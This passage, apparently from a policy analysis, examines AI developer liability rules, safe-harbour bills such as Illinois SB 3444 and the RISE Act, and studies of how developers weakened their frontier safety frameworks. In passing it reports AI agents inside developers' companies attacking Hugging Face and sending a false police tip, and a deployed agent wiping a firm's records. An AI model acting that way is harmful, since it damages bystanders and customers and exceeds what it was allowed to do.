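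Most of these rules help a victim who already knows which company to sue, but the victim of a cyberattack may have no idea that an AI model was involved. A duty to report incidents and stronger penalties for hiding them would help. The ARCH Act contains neither, although its six-year time limit starts only when the victim discovers, or should have discovered, the injury.

### Open models and customers' markets

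Kahn reports two other worries about strict liability, that it could curtail open-source AI and that it might push developers into their customers' businesses.

A company that publishes its model's weights loses control of the model and may also earn nothing from most downloads, so it cannot cover compensation by raising prices. If its liability were unlimited, it might stop publishing weights, and researchers and small firms would lose models they can inspect and adapt. A state court might also find it hard to collect from a foreign developer, in which case the rule would mainly discourage open releases by domestic developers.

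Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, replies that the law long ago discredited the idea that charities may cause harm with impunity, and that giving code away does not excuse carelessness. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open models to the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Both are good arguments against immunity. But a developer of open models could accept the duty of care that Choi defends and still object to a rule that makes it pay even when it has been careful.

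The ARCH Act offers a partial compromise. A company that releases weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by models that others derive from its own. The Act does not cover small developers that stay below its computing threshold. Five years is still a long time to be liable for software that anyone can modify, particularly since people can be expected to remove the safeguards. The developer cannot easily prevent such harm after release, so the law would work by influencing whether it releases the weights at all.

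The worry about customers' markets follows from the cheapest-preventer argument. A developer that must pay for harm its customers cause with a model will want to control how they use it. It could restrict access or demand audits, or it could stop selling the model to law firms and logistics companies and offer their services itself. That might reduce accidents, but it would also leave fewer independent businesses and give more power to companies that are already large.

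The strength of this effect would depend on the rule. Under the ARCH Act, a developer would owe nothing for ordinary business losses, which should limit its incentive to take over a customer's business. A rule that covered every loss would create a much stronger incentive, unless it reduced the developer's share of liability when a deployer had been careless. Developers also have commercial reasons to enter their customers' markets, so it would be hard to tell how much of any expansion was due to liability.

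### Developers that cannot pay

The worked example assumed that each customer's loss was a separate event. If a single flaw would instead hit all 100 customers at once, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The average loss is still $10 million, and halving the risk still costs $1 million. But a developer with only $100 million can't lose more than that, so halving the risk saves it only $500,000 on average, and it won't spend the $1 million. Although the developer is liable for the full loss, it has too little reason to be careful because it would go bankrupt before paying in full.

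The largest developers could pay $1 billion, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. The ARCH Act helps a little by letting victims collect from any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model, and from a parent company that manages the work day to day. Victims cannot collect from passive investors or lenders. The bill does not require insurance, although its findings describe harms too large for victims or deployers to absorb or insure against.

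Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would have to charge at least $10 million a year for the unsafe model and about half that for the safer one, so retraining would save the developer far more than it cost. This works only if the insurer can check that the retraining reduced the risk, and insurers have almost no record of such losses to base a price on.

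At a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October, speakers discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Reactor operators buy private insurance and, after a large accident, all contribute to a shared pool. A similar pool would give each AI developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. But Price-Anderson caps what the industry owes, so losses above the cap would fall on victims or the state unless Congress acted.

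Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter, would make the developer pay before the disaster. Weil has argued for using them when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one that no company could pay for. Suppose a flaw produces twenty $1 million accidents for every $1 billion disaster, and the developer could pay only $100 million after the disaster. To charge it the other $900 million in advance, courts would have to add $45 million to the damages in each small case. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, so an award of 45 times would probably be struck down.

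Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, is not yet a good example of a developer that could not pay for harm. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle a wrongful death suit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. By 13 October Character.ai had filed for bankruptcy, Kahn reports. The filing alone does not establish that lawsuits caused the bankruptcy or that any victim will go unpaid, and Garcia's suit also had a much richer defendant in Google. Better evidence would be that people with injury claims are on the list of Character.ai's creditors and will lose money.

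Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison, a penalty that bankruptcy cannot remove, for the damage their products do. But criminal law generally requires proof of the defendant's state of mind, and Ohm warned at the Senate hearing that hacking statutes written for human intruders may be hard to apply when nobody intended the attack.

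## The view that liability should be divided by contract or limited

A developer that must compensate its customers in full for every accident has good reason to take care, but its customers have less reason to be careful. Some critics of developer liability would therefore let the two sides agree in advance who bears which losses. Others would bar certain lawsuits against developers that disclose their safety practices or pass an audit. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, has proposed both approaches.

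### Splitting the loss in advance

In a variation on the earlier example, 100 customers still each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million, and the developer can still halve the risk for all of them with $1 million of retraining. But each customer can now halve its own risk by spending $5,000 to limit the agent's permissions, instead of $40,000 on monitoring.

| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Average losses that remain | Total |
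|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| The developer | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Every customer | $500,000 | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Developer and customers | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |

The cheapest outcome needs both sides to act, and neither side will if the other bears the whole loss.

A contract that splits each loss equally gives both the developer and its customers a reason to take their precautions. Each customer spends $5,000 to save $12,500 on average, and the developer spends $1 million to save $1.25 million. Any split that gives the developer between 40% and 80% of the loss has the same effect. The developer could also promise to cover all the losses of customers that keep to agreed permissions and none for those that don't, provided it can check their settings.

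A court can reach a similar result by reducing the damages it awards to a careless customer, but it does so years later, for one accident, and nobody knows the amount beforehand. The right division also varies between customers. A florist that lets an agent reorder stock has little to lose, while a hospital using the same model could lose a great deal, and it knows better than the developer which of its systems the agent can reach.

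### Ball's case for contract

Ball made his case in two essays in February 2025. The first, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, covers the history of liability in the United States. For most of that history, Americans settled by contract who would pay if a deal went wrong. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars who wanted safer mass-produced goods began to hold manufacturers strictly liable regardless of the contract's terms. Ball blames this change for, among other problems, malpractice premiums that rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, vaccine makers that closed or left the American market, and towns that removed the diving boards from their swimming pools because they could not get insurance.

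Ball admits that nobody can say how many lives the change saved. He also had to correct the essay's account of product liability. Since 1998, judges following the leading guide on the subject have weighed a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Courts would probably apply that milder test to a claim that a developer had designed its model badly.

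Ball's evidence on the cost of lawsuits is stronger. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that roughly half of the money from tort awards reaches victims, and that lawyers and administration take most of the rest. Under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which pays victims without an ordinary lawsuit, about 85% reaches them.

The second essay, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, sketches an alternative in which AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, on terms that reflected the risk of the job. If a firm used an agent to automate routine paperwork, the developer might promise the firm millions of dollars beyond what its insurance would pay, but offer a hospital much less. The contract could include compensation for bystanders. In return for taking part, developers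 would be immune from tort claims, though they would probably have to publish basic information about their models so that customers could judge the risk. Ball does not think such contracts could handle catastrophes, such as an accidental pandemic that began in a drug company's AI-assisted research.

### Small customers and strangers

By Ball's own account, courts stopped deferring to contracts because large manufacturers offered ordinary buyers terms they could only take or leave. A small firm that wants a frontier model is in much the same position, because few companies sell one. Ball answers that each customer could have its own AI negotiate for it, and that lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. An AI negotiator is little help to a customer with few alternatives. Minimum terms would help more, but lawmakers would then be pricing part of the risk that Ball wants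 the parties to price.

Third parties have no chance to bargain over liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. A contract between a developer and its customer divides only the losses that one of them would otherwise bear. If the accidents in the example hurt outsiders who could not sue, the developer and customer would have no losses to divide, and neither would save money by retraining the model or tightening permissions.

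A reader raised the problem of harm to bystanders in the comments on Hyperdimensional. If a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the bystander is a policy choice that spares the developer, who is better able to prevent the harm. Ball replied that contracts can cover some harm to third parties and that he suspected the remaining cases were relatively rare. The incidents of 2026 count against that guess, since the agents involved attacked Hugging Face and sent a false tip to Philadelphia police. But those agents were working inside their developers' own companies, and Ball would hold developers liable for that kind of accident.

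He also conceded that contract and tort law can work together. If bystanders can still sue for negligence, a developer and its customer have to consider the risk to bystanders, and they can agree by contract which of them pays any judgment. This keeps most of the benefits of contract, but developers would lose the immunity that was meant to attract them.

### Protection in return for an audit

Ball's framework, published in April 2025, covers misuse, where someone uses a model to cause harm and the victim sues the developer. He compares frontier developers to phone and electricity companies. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because a phone has so many possible misuses that no company could pay for them all, and intelligence has even more.

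Ball also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent sold by the Chinese start-up Monica AI, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm had caused harm with Manus, Ball argues, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed.

The comparison with electricity is weak for a company that hosts its own model. A power company cannot tell what its customers do with the current, but a host can read requests and refuse them. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. The comparison works better for models that anyone can download. Ball thinks negligence would in practice become strict liability for those models, because a victim could always argue that the developer would have had better safeguards if it had kept the weights private.

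Phone and power companies are also heavily regulated, and Ball offers AI developers a lighter version of the same exchange:

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators, which must be independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants protection chooses a regulator, meets its published standards and passes an audit every year.
3. While the developer holds its certificate, victims cannot sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
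4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its regulator withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission audits the regulators and can revoke a licence, which ends the protection of every developer that the regulator certified.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, since each could lose its protection because of another's misconduct. Ball calls it a blunt instrument. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the commission might hesitate to use a penalty that would also punish careful companies.

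Ball would accept a smaller safe harbour, such as one covering only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts could either presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or give the developer no special protection. His proposal leaves civil rights and consumer protection laws unchanged. Developers would also remain liable for accidents with models they use themselves, so OpenAI could not have used the safe harbour against a claim from Hugging Face.

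Ball's text is less clear about the company whose records the logistics firm's agent wiped. It protects developers from claims over misuse and preserves claims over their own use of their models. In this case nobody misused the model, since the employee asked for an ordinary repair, and the developer was not the one using it. Such accidents may well become common as firms give agents more to do.

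### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, better known as SB 3444, would protect developers from claims over the largest disasters. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. It covers "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, if a frontier model caused or materially enabled them in one of two ways:

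- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- through conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

Under the bill, a critical harm involving the weapon must also reach the threshold for deaths or damage, though some press reports treat the weapon as a separate kind of critical harm.

A developer would not be liable for such a disaster, even if it had been careless, as long as it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, which uses almost the same thresholds, would make developers liable even if they had been careful.

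Ball's smaller safe harbour would protect a developer less as the damage grew, whereas SB 3444 would protect developers only once the damage is enormous. There is an argument for the bill's approach. Ball thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme risks, so the threat of a lawsuit may do little to prevent them, whereas a published protocol at least exists before the disaster. But the bill would also remove liability for $1 billion losses that the largest developers could afford to pay.

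The conditions are easy to meet. The developer must summarise its tests, thresholds and mitigations, and give examples of actions it "may take" at each threshold. It must also explain whether and how it will use outside assessors, but it can apparently answer that it won't. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of this, and the developer can redact trade secrets. A new model does not need its own report if the developer foresees no material difference from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to the European code of practice or to testing by a federal agency, either of which would probably require more of it.

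OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), it praised approaches that focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems". Until then the company had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, according to PPC Land (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

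The experts' forecast has held so far. The bill's official record, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the day of its last deadline. It was still there in mid-June and will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Illinois lawmakers instead approved a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028. The state attorney general would enforce it, and victims could not sue under it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

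### The RISE Act

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from civil claims over errors their products make when professionals, such as doctors, lawyers or engineers, use those products to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card summarising the model's training, tests and limits, and the specification that governs its behaviour. Reckless or wilful misconduct would end the protection.

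Of the safe harbours proposed so far, this one best settles who pays instead. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool already owes the patient a duty of care, has the training to question the tool's output, and usually carries malpractice insurance. The patient, who did not choose the tool, can still sue the doctor.

The bill keeps the professional's duty intact, but it could leave some victims worse off when the professional has been careful. Suppose a model misreads one type of scan, the published documents do not mention the flaw, and no reasonable doctor would have noticed it. The doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

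### A report filed is not a risk reduced

Weil and Arnold object to safe harbours mainly because these remove the incentive to do more than the rules expressly require. If publishing a report freed the developer in the example from all liability, it would publish the report and skip the retraining, because spending $1 million on it would no longer save the developer anything. The customers would limit permissions, and the total cost would be $5.5 million instead of $4 million.

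Weil and Arnold compare this with climate change, where decades of good information about fossil fuels did not stop companies from burning them, because the companies did not pay for the damage. They also warn that insurance cannot replace liability. A company that expects no claims has no reason to insure against them, and even compulsory premiums would stop reflecting the real danger. They propose keeping both disclosure and liability. A developer that follows good practice can already present this to a court as evidence of reasonable care, though a jury can disagree.

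Ball's reader objected to turning that evidence into automatic protection, especially if the industry writes the standards, because companies with money at stake would in effect define their own duty of care. Ball argues that without automatic protection, randomly chosen judges and juries would decide highly technical standards, in whatever order accidents occur. He says one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

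It is better to limit a developer's liability in exchange for an audit than in exchange for a report. An auditor inside the company could find out that a $1 million retraining would halve the risk and require it before anybody was hurt, whereas a victim suing afterwards might never learn that the option existed. For this to work, the auditor must look for such options and have the authority to insist on them. If the developer only had to complete a checklist of required documents, it would get the same protection for doing much less.

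Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that blanket immunity would usually be unworkable, as would treating all AI as a product or all of it as a service. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for general-purpose models because it is flexible and accounts for the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. A negligence rule answers part of Ball's worry that liability will drive useful technology away, without giving careless developers immunity.

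### The dispute over a federal waiver

At a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 15 September 2026, Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent replied that the government should not give the AI companies the liability exemption they were asking for, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver.

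Bessent repeated this on CNBC six days later, Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted. He accused them of warning that AI might destroy the world while asking the government for a "liability shield".

The request that FedScoop cites was much smaller. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between developers, apparently so they could discuss a slowdown without breaking competition law. The waiver would not stop anyone from suing over harm caused by a model, and the law Amodei proposed in November would keep developers liable for carelessness. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is closer to what Bessent described, but that was a state bill.

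Bessent's refusal leaves existing law in place and does not commit the administration to strict liability. Congress could still limit developers' liability without calling it a waiver. Tort law is mostly state law, so a federal statute that overrode state rules on AI, like the Senate draft in September, could protect developers from some claims if its wording were broad enough.

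## How much the commitments have weakened

Defenders of the revisions say developers replaced promises they could not keep with more realistic ones. Critics say developers gave up protections without being open about it. Each side can quote passages that support its view, because a framework contains dozens of commitments and a revision can loosen some while tightening others. Three recent assessments go beyond selected quotations. One counts the changes, another scores the texts, and the third reports grades from a panel of experts.

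### Counting the changes

For *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu paired each version with its successor and traced all 710 commitments in twelve of these pairs. Zhu counted any statement binding a company to a practice as a commitment, even if it used "may" rather than "must".

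Zhu compared the two versions to see whether the company had kept, tightened, loosened, or removed each older commitment, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Zhu also listed new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a test result.

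Zhu then compared every material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu classed a change as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partly announced if the company named the commitment or its general area without saying how it had changed, and silent otherwise. Posts by employees in a personal capacity did not count, so Karnofsky's long defence of version 3.0 did not affect how Anthropic's changes were classed.

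The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's account does not identify. It has a strict form and a lenient one:

- strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

When OpenAI replaced its beta framework with version 2, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 57% (24 of 42) if the partly announced ones are included, and 24% (10 of 42) if they are not.

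Eight of the twelve revisions came with some kind of account, and those eight contain 392 material changes. Across these changes, the strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. In about a third of the changes, which account for the difference, the company pointed to an area of the framework without saying what had changed there. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so neither rate can be calculated for it.

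| Revision | Loosened, removed or moved | Tightened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
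| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict reading. Companies that listed more separate items tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. A redline works best because it marks every edit. Zhu traced one revision for which Anthropic had published a redline, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found all five material changes marked in it. A reader of only the changelog and version history would have missed one of the five and learned of another without its direction. Anthropic has published redlines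 for five smaller revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest.

### Which way the commitments moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) loosened, removed or moved a commitment. No single company accounts for this, since the share stays between 67% and 78% when Zhu leaves out each developer in turn.

The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counted as a tightening, the loosened share would fall to 48% of all material changes. That assumption favors the developers as much as possible, because a new commitment can be weak or can replace a stronger one. Anthropic, for example, offered its new Risk Reports in place of its pause commitment. Judging whether the frameworks became weaker overall therefore requires weighing a new duty to publish against an old duty to pause, as well as counting changes.

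Zhu also counted a change as a loosening if it loosened a commitment in some ways and tightened it in others. Without these 54 mixed cases, the share is 70%. One of them is Meta's rule for models it judges high risk, whose heading changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Despite the headings, the two rules may differ little in practice, because the old one already let Meta release such a model once it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. The new rule also requires strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack. Meta announced the change plainly in its changelog.

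Developers were less forthcoming about loosened commitments than tightened ones. On the strict reading, 70% of loosenings were silent, against 52% of tightenings, and loosenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. So developers left out both kinds of change altogether about equally often, but when they loosened a commitment, they were more likely to mention the area without saying that the rule had become weaker.

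Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, described how specialised staff lose sight of the combined effect of their separate decisions. Similarly, the people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and miss individual commitments that changed. That would explain gaps in the changelog, but not why it covers loosened commitments less well. Other sociologists have described organisations that display their formal rules to outsiders and say less about relaxing them. Zhu thinks the results fit this second explanation better but infers no intent, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they have added.

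### Edits the companies did not mention

Some of the silent changes affected central parts of the frameworks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a softer duty for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The company had to reduce interim risk, and could do so with stopgap measures approved by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It kept a narrower duty to pause training in some cases. Part of the retreat from pausing came sixteen months before Anthropic announced version 3.0, and Zhu found no mention of the softer wording in the company's account of the October revision.

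In its beta framework, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen the testing of its models. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the difference. OpenAI also added a footnote saying that models fine-tuned or otherwise derived from a model below the High threshold would not ordinarily need additional safety measures. Steven Adler criticised this change, which the changelog also omits.

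Google DeepMind gave a misleading impression when it announced in September 2025 that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Its threshold for AI research had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version removed the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates".

A company can also change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced the file but kept the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as corrected spellings, but two that Meta made to version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025 were material. Meta narrowed the framework's coverage from models that match or exceed the most capable ones available to only those that exceed them. It also changed the trigger for its rule against release from a "catastrophic outcome" to a "threat scenario".

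xAI's revisions are the hardest to follow, because the company has explained none of them. Its August 2025 framework allowed release only if a model gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. In June 2026 xAI replaced that limit with a general judgement about whether each risk is acceptable.

### How far to trust the counts

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments under rules Zhu wrote. The same model repeated the coding three times, fresh copies of it recoded 249 disputed cases, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu settled the disagreements. No second person coded anything independently, which Zhu calls the study's most serious limitation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied.

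The models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and which way they went, but much less about whether a company had announced a change. On that question, the two other Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change had been announced or only partly announced.

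The lenient rate is less certain than the strict rate. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu decided that many changes first coded as silent were partly announced. But the strict rate depends on how finely one divides a document. It falls to 49% if each section counts as one unit, and as announced when the company identified any change in it.

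Zhu's totals leave out the five Anthropic revisions published with redlines, since their rate is zero by definition. The pooled figures therefore describe only revisions for which the company published less than a full comparison.

Every material change also counts equally, however important it is. Microsoft's move from discussing its framework every six months to every twelve counted as one loosening, and so did the removal of Anthropic's duty to pause training. A framework that lost its most important rule but tightened a dozen minor ones would therefore appear stronger overall on this measure.

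Finally, Zhu compared texts and did not examine the companies' conduct. A developer can loosen a rule and still follow the old version, or leave a rule unchanged and not follow it.

### How much there was to weaken

A framework that committed its developer to little from the start can't be weakened much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0% and 100% on every criterion and weighted the results. Firm wording scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

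Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard and think low scores may be natural for such a young field. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Best practices combined |
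|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who objects and who audits | 20% | 75% |

The 54% figure is evidence against the claim that stricter promises are unrealistic, at least for governance, where other industries have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The figure is less persuasive for the most expensive safeguards. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the leading five, and such a company may find it easy to make promises it will never have to carry out. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third with 24%, write its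 framework.

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's version 2.2, so their 34% does not reflect the removal of the pause commitment. But xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and each lost points. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. By August it had dropped the testing commitment and said only that it "may notify" the authorities. It had also removed capability thresholds that were in the February draft, and Stelling and colleagues cite evidence that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded those for cybersecurity.

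Google DeepMind changed its commitment from saying it "will" update its safety cases through further testing to saying it "may" do so if monitoring shows a need. It replaced the names of three internal councils responsible for oversight with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also added a clause that lets it consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much the model adds to the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such clauses.

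OpenAI has weakened its commitment to look for risks that nobody has yet listed. In its beta framework, it committed to a dedicated workstream for this and admitted that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Version 2 has no equivalent commitment. Almost every company scored zero on having a process to find such risks, and none scored above 10%.

The scores have some of the same weaknesses as Zhu's count. The researchers judged whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch anything. Reasonable readers could also disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. The scores are better evidence of how vague the frameworks were than of small differences between companies.

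### A panel's view of the pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that four leading developers had retreated from their promises to pause. It covers nine companies, including several with no framework. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence the Institute had gathered up to 3 June and gave each company school-style grades in six areas.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework |
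|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board", and the Institute recommends that the company reverse it. The panel still rated Anthropic's framework the best of the nine, for its detailed thresholds and outside reviews. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, when its policy still contained the pause commitment. Its framework could lose an important promise and remain the strongest in the industry because the others promise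 so little.

The grades are weak evidence of change over time. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, not every expert graded every area, and the Institute published only the averages. The Institute also campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Readers can check its finding on pause pledges against the texts it judges.

The finding is clearly right for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it depends on how much weight one gives to the clause on rivals in version 2, since that version still requires the company to halt development at the Critical level. The finding has even less support for Meta if it refers to the high-risk rule, whose heading changed more than its content. One reviewer thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments, but in December 2025, three months after version 3.0 of the company's framework appeared, METR found that it contained conditions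 for halting both development and deployment. Either METR read the conditions generously or the reviewer read them strictly, and their discretionary wording allows both readings.

Zhu's table shows that Meta and Google DeepMind both tightened more commitments than they loosened in their 2026 revisions. The panel's judgment of those revisions seems to contradict this because it covered only one type of commitment, while Zhu counted all types.

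### Did version 3.0 lower any of Anthropic's safeguards?

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard when it published version 3.0. Of the 69 commitments in the old text, Zhu counts 56 that Anthropic loosened, removed or moved in that revision, and only four that it tightened. Williams and Freund are describing safeguards, which are things the company does, such as filtering requests about biological weapons or limiting who can reach the model weights, while Zhu is counting things the company has said it will do, often in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

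Many of the 56 concern future actions. Anthropic's old policy said the company would pause training if a new model's abilities required a security standard the company had not met, and that it would delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic never had to do either, and removing those promises did not change its existing filters or security controls.

Other commitments, however, applied to current work. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably better than the last one tested, which Anthropic defined as having four times the effective computing power or six months of further training and improvement. Version 3.0 removes the trigger based on computing power, and its nearest equivalent to the assessment is a Risk Report due every three to six months. Anthropic also dropped, without replacing it, a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might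 need stronger safeguards. It moved its plans for security audits, which had included independent testing by well-known experts, into its Frontier Compliance Framework, where the wording is more general. Anthropic did not mention the last two changes in its account of the revision.

Williams and Freund are right about the protections on Anthropic's models, but version 3.0 loosened the company's promises about how it looks for new dangers and who checks its security. Zhu's figure shows that outsiders can no longer point to the old text if Anthropic tests less or cancels an audit. It doesn't show that Anthropic has done either.

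Williams and Freund also feared that other developers would follow Anthropic and lower their own commitments. Four other developers have revised their frameworks since version 3.0. xAI and Naver loosened more commitments than they tightened, while Meta and Google DeepMind tightened more than they loosened. This is too little evidence of a general weakening, and the counts do not show that any of the four was responding to Anthropic.

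### What would settle the question

The dispute over the texts is the easiest to resolve. Zhu has published the documents, the rules and every coding decision, so a few people with no stake in the result could recode the sample to check whether the 64% holds. They could also weight each commitment by importance, agreeing the weights before seeing which companies had loosened what. SaferAI could score successive versions of the same framework by one method, which would credit new commitments as well as penalise lost ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so scores that reflect version 3.0 may already exist.

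To tell whether the companies have become less careful, somebody would need to compare a developer's testing, security and release decisions before and after a revision, because the texts of the commitments cannot show this. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are better placed to do this than outsiders. For instance, they could report whether Anthropic still runs a full assessment when a model's effective computing power rises fourfold, which it no longer promises to do.

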